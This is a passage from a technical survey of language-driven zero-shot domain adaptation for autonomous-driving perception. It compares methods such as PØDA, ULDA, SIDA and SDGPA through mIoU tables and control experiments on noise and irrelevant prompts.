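PØDA starts from the source-only model and trains it further. In each round, it computes the early features of source images and uses PIN to apply a randomly chosen style from the store. It then passes the altered features through the rest of the backbone to the classifier and compares the output with the original Cityscapes labels. Only the classifier's weights change. Training takes 2,000 rounds, or about 14 minutes, and the finished model runs as fast as the source-only model.

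The method avoids new labelling by reusing the existing labels, which assumes that the change of condition leaves every label correct. This is nearly true for nightfall. It can fail for snow, which may bury a kerb, because the altered features and the label both still come from a street where the kerb is visible.

Two experiments support the details of the design. Altering a later layer's features as well as the first layer's lowered the night score from 25.03 to between 21.05 and 23.43, depending on the layer. This fits the view that later layers represent content more than style. A classifier trained from scratch on altered features, without first being trained on normal ones, scored 36.73 in snow, below the source-only model's 39.28, so altered features work better as a supplement to normal ones than as a substitute.

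### What PØDA gained

Fahes and colleagues compared PØDA with the source-only model and with CLIPstyler (Kwon and Ye, 2022). CLIPstyler also uses CLIP and a prompt, but it changes pixels. It trains a network of about 615,000 parameters to repaint a picture until its CLIP embedding fits the prompt. The team repainted Cityscapes images this way and retrained the classifier on them. The table gives mIoU, with the mean and standard deviation over five training runs for the two adapted models.

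| Source and test images | Prompt | Source-only | CLIPstyler | PØDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes to ACDC night | "driving at night" | 18.31 | 21.38 ± 0.36 | 25.03 ± 0.48 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC snow | "driving in snow" | 39.28 | 41.09 ± 0.17 | 43.90 ± 0.53 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC rain | "driving under rain" | 38.20 | 37.17 ± 0.10 | 42.31 ± 0.55 |
| Cityscapes to GTA5 | "driving in a game" | 39.59 | 38.73 ± 0.16 | 41.07 ± 0.48 |
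| GTA5 to Cityscapes | "driving" | 36.38 | 31.50 ± 0.21 | 40.08 ± 0.52 |

PØDA improved on the source-only model in all five tests, by 1.5 to 6.7 points. These gains are several times larger than the spread between training runs, so luck in training doesn't explain them. But the gain also depends on the test images. On two other collections of night scenes, the same adapted model gained less: 4.4 points on Nighttime Driving (from 29.61 to 33.98) and 3.3 on NightCity (from 25.63 to 28.90), which has 1,299 test images from cities around the world. A developer who expected the 6.7-point gain from ACDC's night scenes would have overestimated the gain on NightCity by about a factor of two.

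The gains are also small compared with the performance lost. On night images, PØDA recovers about a seventh of the drop from the model's daytime score on Cityscapes.

CLIPstyler made the model worse in three of the five tests, including a loss of nearly five points from GTA5 to Cityscapes. Fahes and colleagues show repainted pictures with pieces of snowy road or of an Atari game on the buildings. The classifier then learns to label snowy road as building. They argue that PØDA avoids such errors because it changes so little. CLIPstyler's results show that following a correct description of the target can leave a model worse than no adaptation. They don't prove that changing pixels is a bad idea, because CLIPstyler is a tool for artistic effects.

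The scores for single classes, which Fahes and colleagues also give, are less even than the averages. At night, the IoU for cars more than doubled, from 23.08 to 50.89, and cars, sky and trains together account for half of the total gain. People rose from 21.62 to 28.80. Traffic lights got worse in all four tests that started from Cityscapes:

| Test images | Traffic lights, source-only | Traffic lights, PØDA | People, source-only | People, PØDA |
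|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC night | 24.51 | 23.70 | 21.62 | 28.80 |
| ACDC snow | 56.26 | 52.68 | 47.73 | 50.51 |
| ACDC rain | 50.12 | 45.39 | 47.99 | 50.39 |
| GTA5 | 39.33 | 33.14 | 57.50 | 62.69 |

The loss at night is small enough to be chance, but the other three losses are harder to attribute to chance. A safety claim usually concerns particular objects, and a developer who saw only that mIoU rose in rain would not know that the model had become worse at labelling traffic lights.

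### Many styles from one sentence

Fahes and colleagues also varied the number of mined styles. For each number below 2,975, they averaged over five random selections.

| Styles used | mIoU on ACDC night |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.00 ± 5.01 |
| 10 | 22.04 ± 1.24 |
| 100 | 23.90 ± 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 24.27 ± 0.70 |
| 2,975 | 25.03 ± 0.48 |

With a single style, the average is lower than the source-only model's, and the result depends heavily on which style is used. Ten styles give more than half of the full gain.

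Results with a real photograph are similar. In the 2024 paper, Fahes and colleagues took one night image at random from ACDC's training set and used AdaIN to copy its channel statistics onto all the source features. This scored 18.15 ± 3.65, no better than the unadapted model. They then replaced the prompt's embedding with the same photograph's CLIP embedding and mined a separate style from every source image, as in PØDA. This variant, which they call PIDA, scored 24.29 ± 1.07 at night, 43.66 ± 0.99 in snow and 42.66 ± 1.21 in rain.

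One photograph used in this way is therefore about as good as one sentence. This is a favourable result for sentences, since everything else in the comparison is the same. It also suggests that the variety of the styles contributes a lot to the gain, which fits the team's finding that random changes to the channel statistics and even irrelevant prompts raise some scores.

An earlier comparison with adaptation to a real image was less controlled. SM-PPM, another method that adapts to one unlabelled target image, gained 1.5 points when adapting to night scenes, while PØDA gained 6.7. SM-PPM gained more when adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes, at 8.8 points to PØDA's 3.7. The two methods use different networks, and Fahes and colleagues warn that the absolute scores are not comparable.

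### Learning the word for the scene

A prompt such as "driving at night" names both the content of the pictures (driving) and their style (night). In the 2024 paper, Fahes and colleagues found that the whole phrase gave 25.03, compared with 23.74 for "night" alone and 22.81 for "driving" alone. The content word helps, but "driving" is only a guess at a good description of Cityscapes.

They therefore compute a better one. CLIP's text encoder first converts each word into a vector, and a developer can also give it a vector that corresponds to no word. They start from the phrase "[concept] in clear weather" and adjust the vector for [concept] until the phrase's embedding is as close as possible to the embeddings of the source images. They call the adjusted vector S\*. They then replace "in clear weather" to get phrases such as "S\* at night" or "S\* in snow", and mine styles as before. The procedure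 needs only source images.

| Prompt | Night | Snow | Rain | GTA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "driving" plus condition | 25.03 ± 0.48 | 43.90 ± 0.53 | 42.31 ± 0.55 | 41.07 ± 0.48 |
| S\* plus condition | 25.16 ± 0.31 | 44.72 ± 0.24 | 42.78 ± 0.35 | 42.90 ± 0.17 |
| S\* alone | 21.90 ± 0.19 | 44.04 ± 0.34 | 43.25 ± 0.45 | 42.54 ± 0.29 |

The learned concept adds 1.8 points on GTA5, less than a point in snow and rain, and almost nothing at night. Running too many mining steps also does less harm with the phrase than with the original prompt. This may matter more than the extra points, because nobody can tune the number of steps for a condition that has no test images.

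The last row casts doubt on the idea of adapting to a named condition. In rain, S\* with no mention of the weather scored slightly higher than "S\* under rain", and in snow and on GTA5 naming the condition added less than a point. Naming the condition made a clear difference only at night, when it was about three points.

### One model for several conditions

PØDA produces a separate classifier for each prompt, so a car that may meet both rain and snow needs two classifiers and a way to choose between them. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unified Language-driven Zero-shot Domain Adaptation* that the information needed to choose may not be available in practice. It would be hard to supply at dusk in sleet. Their method, ULDA, trains one classifier for a whole list of described conditions. It keeps PØDA's two stages and adds three components.

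PØDA pulls every part of a scene towards the same sentence, whether it shows a bus or the road. ULDA addresses this with hierarchical context alignment, which adds finer descriptions such as "the bus in rain" and "the road in rain". It uses the source labels to find the positions that belong to the bus, averages the features there, and pulls the average towards the bus sentence and away from the others. A further loss does something similar for individual pixels.

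Domain consistent representation learning preserves the relations between classes. It averages the visual features for each class in each condition and computes how similar each average is to every other. It also computes the similarities between the corresponding sentences, and penalises the squared difference between the two sets of similarities. For example, if the sentences about a rider in snow and a bicycle in snow are close together, their visual features should be too.

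The text-driven rectifier acts when the classifier is being trained. Mined features still differ from real night or snow features, so the program computes a second mean and standard deviation directly from the text embedding. It restyles the features with them and adds a small, learned share of the result to the original. Yang and colleagues trained the model on Cityscapes and four prompts and tested it on ACDC:

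| | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 49.98 | 18.31 | 38.20 | 39.28 | 36.4 |
| PØDA, one classifier per condition | 51.54 | 25.03 | 42.31 | 43.90 | 40.7 |
| ULDA, one classifier for all | 53.55 | 25.40 | 44.94 | 46.00 | 42.5 |

A single classifier that beats four specialised ones removes an obstacle, since a system that picks a classifier by condition can pick the wrong one. Removing the added components lowered the mean to 39.67, so they more than make up for the performance lost by sharing one classifier. The gains of two points or more in fog, rain and snow look reliable. Better use of the text seems to help least at night, where the model is weakest. The night gain over PØDA is 0.37, less than the spread between PØDA's own training runs, and night scores for this backbone have hardly changed since 2022: 25.03 for PØDA, 25.16 with the learned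 concept and 25.40 for ULDA.

*PiCaZo* also aims to avoid separate models. It combines a new version of PIN with contrastive losses that compare features pixel by pixel, and reports an average improvement of 3.6% over its baseline on three datasets. Some of its components are for particular conditions. One contrastive step is for night vision, another aligns rain and fog features, and a third adapts the decoder to fog. A developer adapting a model to sandstorms would have no equivalent component and no labelled images to develop one with, so the improvement may not extend to sandstorms.

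### Object detection

PIN doesn't depend on the task, because it changes features before they reach any task-specific layer. Fahes and colleagues put it into Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, trained on the clear-day images of the Diverse Weather Dataset. They compared it with *CLIP the Gap*, a 2023 method by Vidit, Engilberge and Salzmann that also uses CLIP to help a detector generalise from a single domain. On rainy nights PØDA reached a mAP of 20.5, compared with 18.7 for *CLIP the Gap*. In the other three conditions PØDA scored 5.9 to 7.9 points higher.

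This comparison doesn't include the same detector without adaptation, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the prompt and how much from the detector and its training. A second experiment, with a different detector, YOLOF, does include that baseline. PØDA raised YOLOF's mAP in artificial fog by only 1.5 points, to 35.4.

Detectors are harder to adapt because they must find objects before they can name them. *UPRE* (2025) treats the problem as two separate biases. It learns a prompt to correct detection errors and alters the style of the features to correct for the change of domain. Using either correction alone gave worse results than using both, so restyling the features does not seem to be enough for detection.

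In *Prmpt2Adpt*, Farrukh, Wali and colleagues (2025) adapt PIN for drones, which can't carry a large model or a full set of training images. They use a compressed version of CLIP as the backbone of a "teacher" detector, restyle a small set of source features to match a prompt, and briefly retrain the teacher on them. The teacher then labels images to train a much smaller "student" detector, which detects objects in flight. They report accuracy they describe as competitive with existing methods, and adaptation up to seven times faster.

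Two details affect how far this counts as adaptation from a sentence. The student learns from the teacher's labels in the early stages of deployment, which is test-time adaptation. The compressed CLIP also matched drone pictures poorly with descriptions of their surroundings until Farrukh and colleagues retrained it on four collections of aerial images, with captions written by a language model. A developer who moves to an unusual viewpoint therefore can't assume that CLIP will match pictures to descriptions well, but can partly check this in advance by embedding available pictures from that viewpoint along with their descriptions.

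### Dropping the fixed list of conditions

All the segmentation methods that start from PØDA's procedure need their prompts before training. If a car adapted to fog, night, rain and snow is to drive in a region with dust storms, the developer has to write a new prompt and train again. *Generalized prompt-driven zero-shot domain adaptive segmentation with feature rectification and semantic modulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by transforming the features of each incoming image to look like source features, then applying the ordinary source model. The PØDA-based methods do the reverse, making source features look like the target during training.

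The transformation aligns the style of early features with a memory bank of styles from the source domain, then uses language to guide how it scales and shifts later features. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and the model needs no retraining for a new condition.

This suits a car whose driving conditions can't be predicted. The source domain is also the only one for which the developer has plenty of images, so the model has a well-defined destination for its features. But the developer no longer names a target domain in advance, which brings the method close to domain generalization. With PØDA, a developer can at least point to a training step aimed at snow, whereas here any claim about snow has to rest on how well the transformation undoes changes of appearance in general.

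## Training on images generated from a sentence

A text-to-image model turns a sentence into pictures that a developer can inspect and then train on. The developer can see whether the pictures resemble a snowy street, for example, which nobody can judge by looking at a restyled feature map. Most of the methods in this section use Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model.

### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

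Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, give the standard equations. An encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z₀. Training then mixes the latent with random noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t increases. At 0.81, the result is 0.9 times the image plus 0.44 times the noise. At 0.01, it is 0.1 times the image plus 0.995 times the noise, so almost nothing of the image is left. A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise from z_t, t and a condition c, such as an encoded caption, by minimising

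E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, and decodes the result. The prompt affects every prediction. Developers usually strengthen its effect by making two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and using

ε_without + s · (ε_with − ε_without)

When the guidance scale s is 1, this is the prediction with the prompt. A larger s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

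To edit a photograph, the program can start from a partly noised copy instead of pure noise, or give the network the photograph as an extra input. ControlNet, an add-on network, lets developers guide image generation with an outline, a depth map or a map of pixel labels.

### Keeping the picture and its labels together

The original labels of an edited Cityscapes image stay correct only if every object stays where it was. If the generator paints over a parked car, the model learns a wrong label. CLIPstyler, for example, painted a snowy road on buildings. This mismatch, called label drift, tends to get worse with stronger editing.

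In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for a system that changes the weather in driving videos. They guided the generator with different tracings of the original scene and scored the results by the share of frames that CLIP classified as the requested weather and by an object detector's mAP on the altered frames.

| Guidance | Weather score | Detection mAP |
|---|---|---|
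| Depth map | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| Fine line drawing | 0.56 | 0.652 |
| Final system | 0.95 | 0.659 |

The fine drawing preserves objects but keeps so much of the original picture that the weather often doesn't change. The final system uses fine lines only for things like vehicles, people and traffic signs, and coarser guidance elsewhere. This nearly removes the trade-off, although the weather score measures only whether CLIP recognises the weather, not whether it looks real.

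The earlier *Generalization by Adaptation* (Niemeijer, Schwonberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIDEX, which uses Stable Diffusion to repaint images from a synthetic dataset such as GTA5 as realistic photographs. The researchers saw cars and pedestrians disappear and trees turn into mountains, even with a depth map as guidance. They therefore treated the repainted images as unlabelled and applied existing unsupervised adaptation methods, with labels coming only from the original game images. With a transformer network and GTA5 as the source, DIDEX reached an mIoU of 59.7 averaged over three real-world datasets, compared with 47.4 for the baseline and 55.9 for the best earlier method.

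DIDEX is a domain generalization method because it aims at broad coverage, but its prompts can name the weather. Niemeijer and colleagues tested whether this helps and found no measurable gain on ACDC, which contains real images of bad weather. The model scored 46.9 with a basic prompt and 46.8 when the prompt also named one of 21 conditions, such as "snowy" or "night/darkness". Adding the name of whichever class had appeared least often so far raised the score to 48.8, but adding conditions as well lowered it to 46.6. They suggest that the generator may not draw the conditions realistically enough, or that the adaptation method they used may have trouble with them.

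*DGInStyle*, by Jia, Hoyer and colleagues, works in the opposite direction, starting with a map of pixel labels and generating a picture to fit it. Training a ControlNet on the source domain's images and labels also teaches it the look of that domain, so its pictures vary too little. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues first fine-tune the generator on source images, then train the ControlNet on top of it, and then put the original generator back. Because the fine-tuned generator already produces the source style during training, the ControlNet learns mostly layout.

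The second problem is that the generator works at low resolution and tends to leave out small objects, so the program draws each picture twice, once at normal size and once enlarged in overlapping tiles. It keeps large objects from the first drawing, because the tiles degrade them, and takes everything else from the second. The generated data raised two strong generalization methods' average scores on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world, by 2.5 and 4.3 points.

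### Editing in patches

*ZoDi* (Azuma, Matsui and Maki, 2024) performs zero-shot adaptation to a named target by repainting source images with a diffusion model and training on the originals and copies together, with the original labels for both. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2025) found that ZoDi loses small objects and adds wrong ones. Their method, SDGPA, described in *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation*, reduces mismatches between images and labels when the images are made and limits their effect during training.

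SDGPA uses InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to an instruction such as "Make it rain". Luo and colleagues observed that it preserves layout better on patches of the size it was trained on. They shrink each Cityscapes image until its shorter side matches that size, and then make two altered copies:

- For the synthetic target domain, they cut the whole image into patches that don't overlap, edit each patch and put them back together.
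- For the intermediate domain, they edit one randomly placed patch and paste it back, which gives, for example, a dry street with a square of rain in it.

The intermediate images look odd, but most of each picture is real and correctly labelled. The model first trains on source and intermediate images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). It then trains on intermediate and synthetic target images, but Luo and colleagues stop this stage after 65 of 100 planned epochs because networks tend to fit the common, correct patterns first and the errors later.

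They compared SDGPA with ZoDi and with DAFormer, an unsupervised method that uses unlabelled images from the real target domain. The table gives mIoU for models trained on Cityscapes.

| | Night | Snow | Rain | Fog | GTA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 20.7 | 40.8 | 39.4 | 54.5 | 40.1 |
| ZoDi | 24.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 56.1 | 40.5 |
| SDGPA | 26.9 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 58.8 | 43.4 |
| DAFormer | 30.3 | 44.5 | 41.0 | 58.2 | 47.9 |

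SDGPA's backbone was pre-trained on ImageNet and PØDA's came from CLIP, so comparing each method's gain over its own source-only model is fairer than comparing their scores. SDGPA gained 9.2 points in rain, 6.6 in snow, 4.3 in fog and 6.2 at night, while PØDA gained 4.1, 4.6, 1.6 and 6.7 respectively. Generating whole images therefore seems to help more in bad weather than shifting channel statistics does, but not at night.

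SDGPA also clearly beat DAFormer in snow and rain, which is surprising because SDGPA uses no target images. Luo and colleagues credit the size and variety of the generated set. The generated images also have labels, unlike DAFormer's target images. At night and on GTA5, training on real images scored 3.4 and 4.5 points higher, respectively, than training on generated ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of describing a complex domain change in a text prompt.

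Scores by class, which they give for one training run in snow, show which objects suffer from the editing:

| Class | Source-only | ZoDi | SDGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 39.6 | 50.3 | 53.7 |
| Traffic light | 50.5 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| Car | 60.9 | 75.3 | 71.6 |
| Bicycle | 41.5 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
| Motorcycle | 28.5 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| Rider | 2.8 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

SDGPA improved the labelling of traffic lights, which PØDA had made worse. But both image-based methods made the labelling of bicycles and motorcycles worse, and SDGPA found almost no riders. Label drift is a plausible cause, because image editors can easily blur or redraw thin objects such as bicycle frames. However, riders are rare, so one run is weak evidence about that class.

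The intermediate domain added 2.8 points at night and 2.5 in rain, but nothing in snow. In snow the model did better when the second stage ended after 31 epochs (48.4) than after 65 (47.4) or 100 (46.6). Luo and colleagues recommend stopping when the score on source validation images is high. A developer can follow this rule without target images, but wouldn't have stopped at the best epoch for snow.

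They also set the editing strength separately for each condition, partly by looking at samples, with a text guidance scale of 7 for fog and 20 for rain. Instructions from InstructPix2Pix's training set worked best, so the prompt for night is "Make it evening". Visual checks are an advantage over PØDA, where a developer can't see whether 100 adjustment steps are too many, but they depend on the developer knowing what the condition looks like through the car's camera. A rare condition may also have no equivalent among the editor's training instructions. Even with this tuning, some patches hardly changed and others lost their layout, although Luo and colleagues say such failures are rare.

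### Taking only the style from generated images

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *SIDA*, avoid label drift by never training on the generated pictures themselves. They take only channel means and standard deviations from them and apply these to the features of real Cityscapes images, as PØDA does with its mined styles. If a car vanishes from a generated picture, no label becomes wrong. SIDA prepares its pictures in three steps:

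1. GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, writes a detailed description of a Cityscapes scene.
2. Stable Diffusion draws a new street scene from this description.
3. Stable Diffusion translates the scene into each target condition with a prompt of the form "Driving at [domain]".

SIDA uses only three pictures per condition. Kim and colleagues noticed that generated snow scenes all look about equally snowy, whereas a real one may have so little snow that it resembles rain. To vary the intensity, they use Domain Mix. For each snow picture, the program finds the most similar picture from another target condition, such as rain, and blends the statistics of the two:

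μ_mix = λ · μ_snow + (1 − λ) · μ_rain

The program does the same for the standard deviations. The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each channel. If a channel has a mean of 2 in the snow picture and 1 in the rain picture, λ = 0.7 gives a mean of 1.7. The program then adds a little random noise.

Real conditions also vary within a picture. Rain, for example, can show clearly on one part of the road and hardly at all elsewhere. Patch Style Transfer divides the feature map into a 3 × 3 grid and gives each cell its own mixture, whereas PØDA rescales each channel in the same way across the whole scene.

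Like PØDA, SIDA trains only the classifier, but it gives more weight to examples on which the source model is unsure. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of each pixel's class probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over the image. If the average is below 1, the example has the ordinary weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is 1 plus the average, so an example with an average entropy of 1.2 counts 2.2 times as much as usual.

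| Cityscapes to ACDC | Night | Snow | Rain | Fog | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULDA | 25.40 | 46.00 | 44.94 | 53.55 | 42.47 |
| SIDA | 25.73 ± 0.21 | 46.48 ± 0.59 | 46.45 ± 0.21 | 53.84 ± 0.43 | 43.13 |

SIDA clearly improves on ULDA only in rain, by 1.5 points. In the other three conditions, the gain is half a point or less. Kim and colleagues also report higher scores than ULDA's for fire and sandstorms. SIDA's practical advantage is speed. PØDA took about twice as long as SIDA to adapt from Cityscapes to ACDC, and a version of ULDA that uses every source image took about 12 times as long as SIDA.

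### Whether more pictures add knowledge

SIDA seems to give a model more information about snow, since a picture contains far more detail than the phrase "driving in snow". Kim and colleagues tested this by removing parts of SIDA. The scores are means over the four ACDC conditions.

| Version of SIDA | Mean mIoU |
|---|---|
| Generated images only | 40.58 |
| With Domain Mix | 42.12 |
| With Patch Style Transfer | 42.81 |
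| With both | 42.85 |
| With both and the entropy-weighted loss | 43.13 |

Without the additions, training on the generated pictures scored below ULDA's 42.47 and almost the same as PØDA, which averaged 40.7 with text alone. Most of the later improvement came from Patch Style Transfer, which creates variety by random mixing and adds no new facts about the weather. The mixing also works without generated pictures. When Kim and colleagues applied Domain Mix and Patch Style Transfer to the styles that PØDA mines from text, the average score for adaptation from GTA5 to ACDC rose from 29.33 to 31.17, and for ULDA it rose from 31.08 to 31.64.

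They also varied the number of generated pictures per condition:

| Pictures per condition | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mIoU | 42.53 | 43.13 | 42.51 | 42.44 | 42.53 |

Using 100 generated images worked no better than using one. Kim and colleagues chose three because that number scored highest, but choosing it this way requires labelled target images. With the other four numbers tested, SIDA scores within 0.1 points of ULDA, so nearly all of its average lead over ULDA depends on picking the right number.

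This is roughly what one would expect, because everything in a generated picture comes from the source image, the prompts, the generator's weights and random numbers. Of these, only the prompts and the weights can provide information about snow, and they are the same for every picture. Generating more pictures gives a better estimate of Q, the distribution of pictures the generator produces for a prompt, but doesn't reduce the difference between Q and the real target distribution, P_T. For example, if snow buries the kerb in a third of real scenes but the generator always draws a visible kerb, generating more pictures won't produce a buried one.

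How often each condition appears in Q also depends on the developer. *ADGV-Bench*, a benchmark of generated driving videos from *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), uses prompts that give high weight to sunny and overcast weather, medium weight to rain and night, and low weight to snow and fog. Such weights can be sensible, but the videos can't be used to estimate how often it snows.

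However, a generator trained on web photographs has learned things about snow that the developer doesn't know, and generating more images can reveal more of them. Jia and colleagues set out to use this knowledge. SIDA is also a poor test of it because it reduces every picture to 512 numbers, which can't record whether the kerb is buried, even if the generator draws that correctly.

An experiment with DIDEX avoids this limitation because DIDEX trains on whole images. Niemeijer and colleagues adapted a model from GTA5 using either generated images or real, unlabelled Cityscapes images, and varied how many they used. With up to 29 images, the two kinds worked equally well on Cityscapes. Beyond that, the real images gave increasingly better results there. On BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC, the two kinds mostly remained equal as the number grew. Generated images were thus about as useful as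 real ones for general robustness, but they lacked something specific to Cityscapes that the real images contained. The generator's prompts didn't describe Cityscapes closely, so a better description might have narrowed the gap.

Niemeijer and colleagues list DIDEX as using no real data, although it generates its images with Stable Diffusion, which, like CLIP, learned from real pictures. In their survey, Schwonberg and Gottschalk argue that methods that use extra real images directly have a significant advantage and avoid the real problem of domain generalization.

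### Driving video

Since 2025, much of this work has moved from single images to video. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a two-billion-parameter model that generates driving scenes for training data and simulation. According to the paper, richly annotated driving data limits the variety of scenes, while general video is varied but lacks the geometric and semantic controls that a driving simulator needs. *DriveCtrl* (2026) turns simulator videos into realistic ones and reuses the simulator's labels, with better perception results than competing generators, but so far only for daytime scenes.

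Hu and colleagues generated weather-controlled video and added sunny, rainy and night frames from it to the training set of nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras. A camera-only 3D object detector improved from 35.53 to 37.52 mAP on the real validation set.

However, this isn't zero-shot adaptation, because Hu and colleagues trained their generator on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC. They turned these images into short videos by zooming towards the vanishing point. They also used nuScenes itself, which contains real rain and night scenes. The system can add fog and snow to nuScenes videos, but nuScenes has no real fog or snow scenes for testing whether this helps a detector.

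The length of training may also explain some of the gain. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier studies often trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, but compared it with one trained on real data for half as long. They repeated the comparison on nuScenes, giving every detector the longer training. Real data alone gave 38.4 mAP, and adding data from each of five earlier generators gave between 35.4 and 38.1. Adding data from their own system, Dream4Drive, which inserts three-dimensional objects into real scenes rather than changing the weather, gave 38.7.

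Hu and colleagues don't mention a baseline trained on real frames for the same number of steps, and longer training could have a large effect. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, doubling the training time on real data alone raised the score by 3.9 points, about twice the gain that Hu and colleagues report from generated weather. The two experiments used different detectors, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

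## How much of the measured gain comes from the sentence

Longer training can raise a detector's score even without generated weather, and the gain from a prompt may also have another cause. A model adapted with "driving in snow" may do better in snow only because its training features became more varied, rather than because it adapted to snow. In that case another sentence, or none, might have worked as well. Most of the evidence on this comes from control experiments in the papers that propose the methods.

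### Noise in place of a prompt

Fahes and colleagues trained a version of their source model with random noise, shifting the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel by random amounts redrawn for each batch of training images. The signal-to-noise ratio was 20 decibels, so a typical shift was about a tenth of the size of the signal. The noise contains no information about any weather condition. They then applied PØDA to this model too. Yang and colleagues later added scores for fog.

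| Test images | Source-only | Noise | Prompt | Noise and prompt | Share of prompt's gain matched by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18.31 | 21.07 | 25.03 | 24.86 | 41% |
| Snow | 39.28 | 42.84 | 43.90 | 44.34 | 77% |
| Rain | 38.20 | 42.38 | 42.31 | 43.17 | 102% |
| Fog | 49.98 | 51.48 | 51.54 | 52.87 | 96% |
| GTA5 | 39.59 | 41.54 | 41.07 | 41.73 | 132% |

The last column divides the gain from noise by the gain from the prompt. At night, for example, it is (21.07 − 18.31) / (25.03 − 18.31), or 2.76 / 6.72. Noise did about as well as the prompt or slightly better in rain, in fog and on GTA5, so the prompt's gain in those cases is not evidence that the model adapted to the described condition. The prompt beat noise by about one point in snow and about four at night.

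Noise and the prompt could improve the model in different ways, so a share of 41% doesn't mean that 41% of PØDA's gain at night comes from randomness. If the prompt did only what noise does, it would add nothing to the noise-trained model. The column for both together shows that it added 3.8 points at night, 1.5 in snow, 1.4 in fog, 0.8 in rain and 0.2 on GTA5. The gains in rain and on GTA5 are close to the spread between training runs, but the gain at night is several times larger, so the prompt does something at night that this noise doesn't.

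The percentages are rough because the comparison is not perfectly matched. Fahes and colleagues added the noise while training the source model, whereas PØDA applies its styles in a short second stage. They also did not match the size of the random shifts to the size of PØDA's changes, and a different noise level might do better or worse.

The noise-trained model also uses one classifier for every condition. It averages 39.44 over the four ACDC conditions (Yang and colleagues print 39.69, which doesn't match their four scores). PØDA with one shared classifier and four prompts averaged 39.67, so the four descriptions added almost nothing when one classifier had to handle all the conditions.

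ULDA, the method of Yang and colleagues, did better, with an average of 42.47. They argue that it isn't a degraded form of domain generalization, because starting from the noise-trained model raised its average to 43.33. This shows that the benefits of ULDA and noise only partly overlap. But ULDA also uses class names and the source labels to create its styles, and its lead may come from those rather than from the words for the weather. Running it with "the bus" instead of "the bus in rain" would help to separate these two explanations.

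Yang and colleagues also varied the number of domains that ULDA adapts to at once, from three to six. Scores in rain and snow tended to rise as they added domains, which they attribute to exposure to more diverse conditions. A prompt about fire contains no information about rain, so any improvement in rain from adding fire must come from the variety. But adding sandstorm and fire to the four ACDC conditions raised the rain score only from 44.94 to 45.12 and the snow score only from 46.00 to 46.06.

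### Irrelevant prompts and missing words

Fahes and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the prompt matters. They asked ChatGPT for five paraphrases of each prompt and for six prompts describing random photographs, such as "playful dolphins in the ocean". The table gives the average scores for the relevant prompts (the original and its paraphrases) and for the random ones, along with the scores for the single word "driving".

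| Test images | Source-only | Irrelevant prompts | "driving" | Relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18.31 | 20.45 | 22.81 | 24.82 |
| Snow | 39.28 | 39.95 | 43.34 | 43.90 |
| Rain | 38.20 | 39.33 | 40.65 | 41.81 |
| GTA5 | 39.59 | 38.19 | 40.33 | 41.18 |

Relevant prompts scored 2.5 to 4.4 points higher, so the prompt's meaning matters. Paraphrases also gave similar results, ranging from 24.38 to 25.22 at night, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky choice of words.

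Irrelevant prompts are a weak control, however. On average they did worse than noise in all four tests, and on GTA5 they did worse than no adaptation. PØDA shifts the features of a street image towards whatever the prompt describes, so a prompt about dolphins can make the model worse. Beating such a prompt shows that the right sentence is better than a wrong one, but not that it is better than random variation. Fahes and colleagues suggest that the small gains from irrelevant prompts come from "generalization by randomization rather than adaptation".

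Two of the six irrelevant prompts have some connection to the conditions tested. "Mesmerizing northern lights display" describes a night sky, but it scored 20.05 at night, the lowest of the six. A prompt about the view from a mountaintop scored 42.08 in snow, the highest of the six. Perhaps CLIP associates mountaintops with snow, but the same prompt also scored highest of the six on GTA5, where that association would not help.

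The prompt "driving" is a stricter control because it leaves out only the name of the condition, while the procedure and the number of styles stay the same. Fahes and colleagues found that "driving" gave 88% of the full prompt's gain in snow, 67% at night and 60% in rain. They suggest that the word may cover driving scenes in all styles, which would help the model to generalise. The word "snow" alone scored only 40.45 in snow, about three points less than "driving", so the model improves in snow mainly because the prompt describes road scenes. Adding "in snow" to "driving" raised the score by about half a point, "at night" by 2.2 points and "under rain" by 1.7, though in rain the scores for "driving" alone varied by about a point between runs.

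Longer descriptions helped a little, but not consistently. The shortest night prompt, "night drive", scored 24.97, and a sentence about traveling by car under the stars late at night scored 25.82. In snow, the score rose from 42.61 for "snowy drive" to 44.38 for the longest prompt. In rain, a three-word prompt did as well as the longest one. Fahes and colleagues found no clear correlation between prompt length and performance.

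### When naming the time helps

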